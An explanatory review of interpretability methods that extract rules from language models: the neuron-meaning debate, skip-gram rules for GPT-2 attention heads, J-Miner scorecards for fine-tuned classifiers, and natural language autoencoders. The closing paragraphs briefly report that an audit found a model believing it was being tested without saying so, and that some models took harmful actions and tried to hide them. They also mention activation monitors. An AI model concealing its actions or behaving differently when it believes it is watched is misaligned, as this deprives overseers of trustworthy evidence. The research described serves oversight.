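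In a feedforward network, the weight between two units is the same for every input, but attention layers compute new weights for each text. The word "bank" may be influenced by "river" in one sentence and by "loan" in another, and the strength of either influence depends on how much "bank" attends to the other words. A rule about one word's influence on another therefore has to specify when that influence occurs.

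Many methods avoid this problem by explaining one text at a time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that such methods take the observed attention weights as fixed, so they do not explain how the weights arose. Their own method, described below, tries to turn the attention weights into rules.

### Do neurons have single meanings?

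Extraction is easier if each unit has one recognisable meaning. For years, most researchers thought that neurons in language models did not have a single meaning. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Superposition is the main reason researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

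Late in 2026, several studies challenged this view. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

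The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A reader could reasonably say that this neuron has one function and some weaker, related responses, but a rule needs a threshold, and if the threshold is low, the condition "the *Titanic* neuron is on" would also hold for a text about locomotives.

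Critics have also questioned how much follows from the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how billions of weights combine such responses.

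Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the token "John" both when the text is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Because these inputs are unrelated, a rule based on them would look incoherent, but a rule based on the neuron's output would be simple.

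Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, substituting predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair at best. These results are for strong activations, and the descriptions were less precise for weak ones.

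It is less clear than it was in 2023 that rules for language models need sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Autoencoder features also don't always have a clear meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that only 24% and 26% of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold", although these shares depend on the thresholds they chose. Some of the other features may work mainly by directing attention in the next layer, which a list of associated words would not show.

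Readable units remove one obstacle to extraction, but researchers still have to work out how the units combine. Boix-Adserà's theorem about linear probes also assumes that the whole network computes a small decision tree, which might not be true even if every neuron had a single meaning.

### Rules for attention heads in GPT-2

Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 12 heads in each. A head is a part of an attention layer that computes its own attention weights. If x_i is the list of activations at position *i* in the text, the head's output at position *t* is

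y_t = Σ_i a_ti W_V x_i

where W_V is a matrix of learned weights and a_ti is the attention that position *t* pays to position *i*. The sum covers position *t* and everything before it. The attention comes from a score s_ti for each pair of positions:

s_ti = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_i)

a_ti = exp(s_ti) / Σ_j exp(s_tj)

W_Q and W_K are two more matrices of learned weights. Dividing by the total makes the attention from each position add up to 1, so more attention to one position leaves less for the others.

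A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each x_i as a sum of features, Σ_k f_k(x_i) d_k, where f_k is the activation of feature *k* and d_k is its direction. Friedman and colleagues ignore the small remaining error. A second autoencoder supplies features of the head's output, each with a direction *u*. To find out when such an output feature is active, they substitute the sum of input features into the formulas above:

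y_t · u = Σ_i a_ti Σ_k f_k(x_i) value(k)

s_ti = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) attn(q, k)

The value score, value(k) = (W_V d_k) · u, measures how strongly input feature *k* promotes the output feature. The attention score, attn(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k), measures how strongly feature *q* at the current position draws attention to feature *k* at an earlier position. Both depend only on the learned weights, so they are the same for every text.

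If both scores are high, the output feature should be active whenever *k* appears and *q* appears later. This is a skip-gram rule, written [k] … [q] → u. In the first layer, input features correspond to tokens, so the rules refer to words. For one output feature in this layer, "If" has the highest value score (0.139), and "then" has the highest attention score with "If" (0.132). The rule is therefore that the feature turns on at "then" when "If" came earlier. This rule explains all three example texts that Friedman and colleagues show for the feature, including one ending "If you want to take the risk, then".

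An absence rule arises when another token attracts the attention but does not promote the output. One feature normally turns on at the end of a web address, following the rule [://] … [com]. The value score of "://" is 0.119, and its attention score with "com" is 0.079. For "twitter", the value score is −0.007 and the attention score is 0.097. Suppose all these features have an activation of 10 and no other token attracts attention. Without "twitter", "://" receives all the attention and the output is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter", the attention scores become 7.9 and 9.7, so "://" receives only 14% of the attention and the output drops to 0.11. A person who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this exception.

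Competition for attention can also produce counting rules. If the text in this example contained four copies of "://" and one "twitter", the output would rise from 0.11 to 0.43. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature of GPT-2 that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. A rule that tests only whether a word is present cannot describe this feature.

### How well the attention rules work

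With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs of features for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues therefore narrowed the search:

1. Choose the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, choose the 100 features with the highest attention scores, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by the product of their two scores, or by how much the output feature would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly.
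4. Keep the highest-ranked pairs, and predict that the output feature is active if any of their rules applies.

They sampled 100 output features from every head. For each feature, they took the texts that activated it most and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it, then tested whether the rules could tell the two sets apart. Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Features in higher layers generally needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less accurately.

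The test was fairly easy, because a random text seldom resembles one that strongly activates a feature. Suppose a feature is active at 1% of tokens, and its rules detect 90% of these but also fire at 5% of the others. About 95% of the rules' positive predictions would be right in a balanced test, but only about 15% in ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours rules that fire too often.

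Skip-gram rules also leave out distractors, which are tokens that lower a feature's activation even when the rule matches. In a rough check of the highest-scoring pair for each feature, most features had at least one distractor, such as "twitter". Distractors were present in the first layer and became more common in higher ones. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. Adding one to four copies of it to texts that activated first-layer features lowered the activation further with each copy.

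Even simple rules add up quickly. Each attention head has 2,048 output features, so 100 rules per feature would mean about 29 million rules for GPT-2 small, not counting its feedforward layers. In higher layers, the rules refer to features that need their own rules. If a rule mentions two features and each has 100 rules in the layer below, replacing the features with their rules turns that one rule into 10,000, and a list of 100 such rules into a million. DeepRED had the same problem with much smaller networks.

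### J-Miner

Gao and colleagues aim at a more manageable target, a language model fine-tuned to give one of a few labels. Their main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters. J-Miner finds word-named variables inside the classifier and fits a small rule to them:

1. Run each text through the classifier and record the hidden activations at every token in the upper ten of its 24 layers.
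2. Translate each list of activations into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, and keep the top three words. Discard words that appear in the instructions or name the labels, such as "positive" or "spam".
3. Treat every remaining word as a yes/no variable that is true for a text if the word came up at any token or layer. Discard variables that are true for fewer than 3% of texts.
4. For each variable, compare how often it is true when the classifier answers "yes" and when it answers "no". Keep the 16 variables with the largest differences.
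5. Fit a rule to the classifier's decisions. This can be a Boolean rule with at most five conditions, or a scorecard that adds up a weight for each true variable.

The translation in step 2 uses the Jacobian lens, a technique that Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026. It estimates how a change in one layer's activations would affect the final layer, on average over many texts, and then applies the model's output layer. In step 4, if a variable is true for 70% of the texts that the classifier labels positive and for 20% of the others, the difference is 0.5. The best rule using that variable alone then has a fidelity of 75% when both classes count equally.

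For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all true, although only "bad" appears in the text. The lens outputs "amazing" at the word "soooo". The scorecard reproduces the classifier's negative label because the negative weights of "bad" and "worse" outweigh the positive weight of "amazing".

The table shows the fidelity of the rules on new texts, in per cent.

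| Task | Classifier's accuracy | 16 words from the text | Boolean rule | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Formal or informal sentences | 94.8 | 78.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| Toxic comments | 85.5 | 61.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Film reviews | 94.5 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 90.5 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 88.8 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |

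On average, a single variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions and 16 reproduced 88.8%. The scorecards with 16 internal variables beat those with 16 words on every task, by 17 points on average. Only about 10% of the variables' activations occurred in texts that contained the word itself, and ignoring those activations lowered average fidelity by just 0.2 points, so the variables capture much more than the presence of words. Sarcasm remained difficult, perhaps because it depends on how the parts of a headline relate.

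Gao and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with classifiers built from six models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. Fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%, and internal variables gave higher fidelity than words every time. The method of reading the activations made little difference. In another comparison, sparse autoencoder features gave a fidelity of 91.7% and the Jacobian lens 89.9%, but the lens names its variables.

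These names may still be unreliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise can corrupt the average behind the Jacobian lens, and their improved version also filters out spurious words. J-Miner uses the original version. Gao and colleagues tested whether the variables relate to the text by deleting the words where the most influential variable appeared. This moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often, on average, than deleting random words did. For example, the lens produced "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless" in one comment, and deleting both changed the classification from toxic to non-toxic. But a deletion can change several variables at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one.

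### Do the rules repeat the classifier's mistakes?

Across the six tasks, the classifiers misclassified 281 test texts, and the scorecards gave the same wrong answer for 66.2% of them. The published totals imply that the scorecards matched about 90% of the classifiers' correct answers, so they are much less reliable for an auditor looking for mistakes than their overall fidelity suggests. They matched 77% of the errors for formality but only 55% for sarcasm, where random guessing would match 50%. The scorecards based on words in the text matched 50.9% of all the errors.

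Gao and colleagues also refitted the scorecards to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions, keeping the same variables. These scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the classifier's errors, only about seven percentage points fewer than before. Most of the mistakes must therefore already be present in the variables. If the classifier wrongly treats a comment as hateful, the variable "hate" is probably true for that comment, and any sensible scorecard will then label it toxic. The rule shows that the classifier detected hatred but doesn't explain why.

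Variables from late layers may also contain part of a decision the model has already computed. J-Miner uses layers 14 to 23, and on three tasks the classifier's decision could be read almost perfectly at the end of the prompt from layer 15 onwards. This is less of a concern because rules that used only layer 14 were almost as faithful on these tasks, within 1.8 points. However, the model may still have begun to compute its decision earlier, while processing the text.

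### Running the rules without the classifier

Computing J-Miner's variables requires running the language model whose decisions they explain. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues trained a separate network with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables directly from the text, then applied the same scorecard to the predictions.

| Source of the variables | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| The classifier's own activations | 88.8% |
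| Reader trained to predict the variables | 91.1% |
| Reader also trained on the classifier's verdicts | 93.3% |
| Same type of reader without variables or a rule | 92.8% |

Fidelity rose when the reader supplied the variables, even though it predicted them poorly. The first reader got all 16 variables right for 18.4% of texts and got an average of 3.7 wrong per text. Most of the changes it made to the score were towards the classifier's verdict. A second reader, trained on the verdicts as well as the variables, predicted the variables less accurately overall but raised fidelity further. On sarcasm, where its variables were least accurate, it raised fidelity to 89.3%, from 75.0% with the real variables.

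The reader seems to have learned to set the variables so that the scorecard gives the right verdict. This is useful for replacing the classifier with a smaller model, but it makes the scorecard a worse explanation. A variable named "amazing" may be true simply because the reader predicts a positive verdict. Even a visible 16-variable rule with a high fidelity score can therefore rely on variables that no longer describe what happens in the original network.

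### Larger models and open-ended text

Both projects cover only a small part of what language models do. Friedman and colleagues describe one attention head at a time and do not combine their rules into predictions of the next token. J-Miner explains classifiers with at most seven labels. The variables in both projects' rules also come from a network (a sparse autoencoder, the classifier or a text reader), so the rules explain how features combine but not how those features are detected.

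Other rule extractors for language models share this limit. Gao and colleagues mention NEUROLOGIC, which builds rules from neurons that exceed a threshold, and MechaRule, which looks for small groups of neurons whose removal disrupts a rule. Research on attention also relies on old, small models. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces GPT-2's components with networks that use sparse features. The attention layers need about 10 to 20 active features per token, and later layers generally need more.

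For the largest models, some researchers have turned to prose descriptions instead of rules. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from it. They applied this method to three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and used it in the safety audit before Opus 4.6 was released. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

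Prose can express ideas that would be awkward as conditions in a rule, but it lacks much of what makes rules useful. Each description covers the activations at one point in one text, so a reader can't apply it to new inputs, and a solver can't check it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

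Leading laboratories now give complete explanations a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

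Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have made more progress. Understanding models has also become more urgent, because newer ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have taken harmful actions and tried to hide them. Laboratories choose methods they expect to be useful soon, so their choices do not show that complete explanations are impossible. Anthropic now uses monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A monitor that only flags text as safe or unsafe is much more like J-Miner's classifiers than like a model that writes open-ended text. Short rules might therefore work for such monitors, but Gao and colleagues did not test their method on any.
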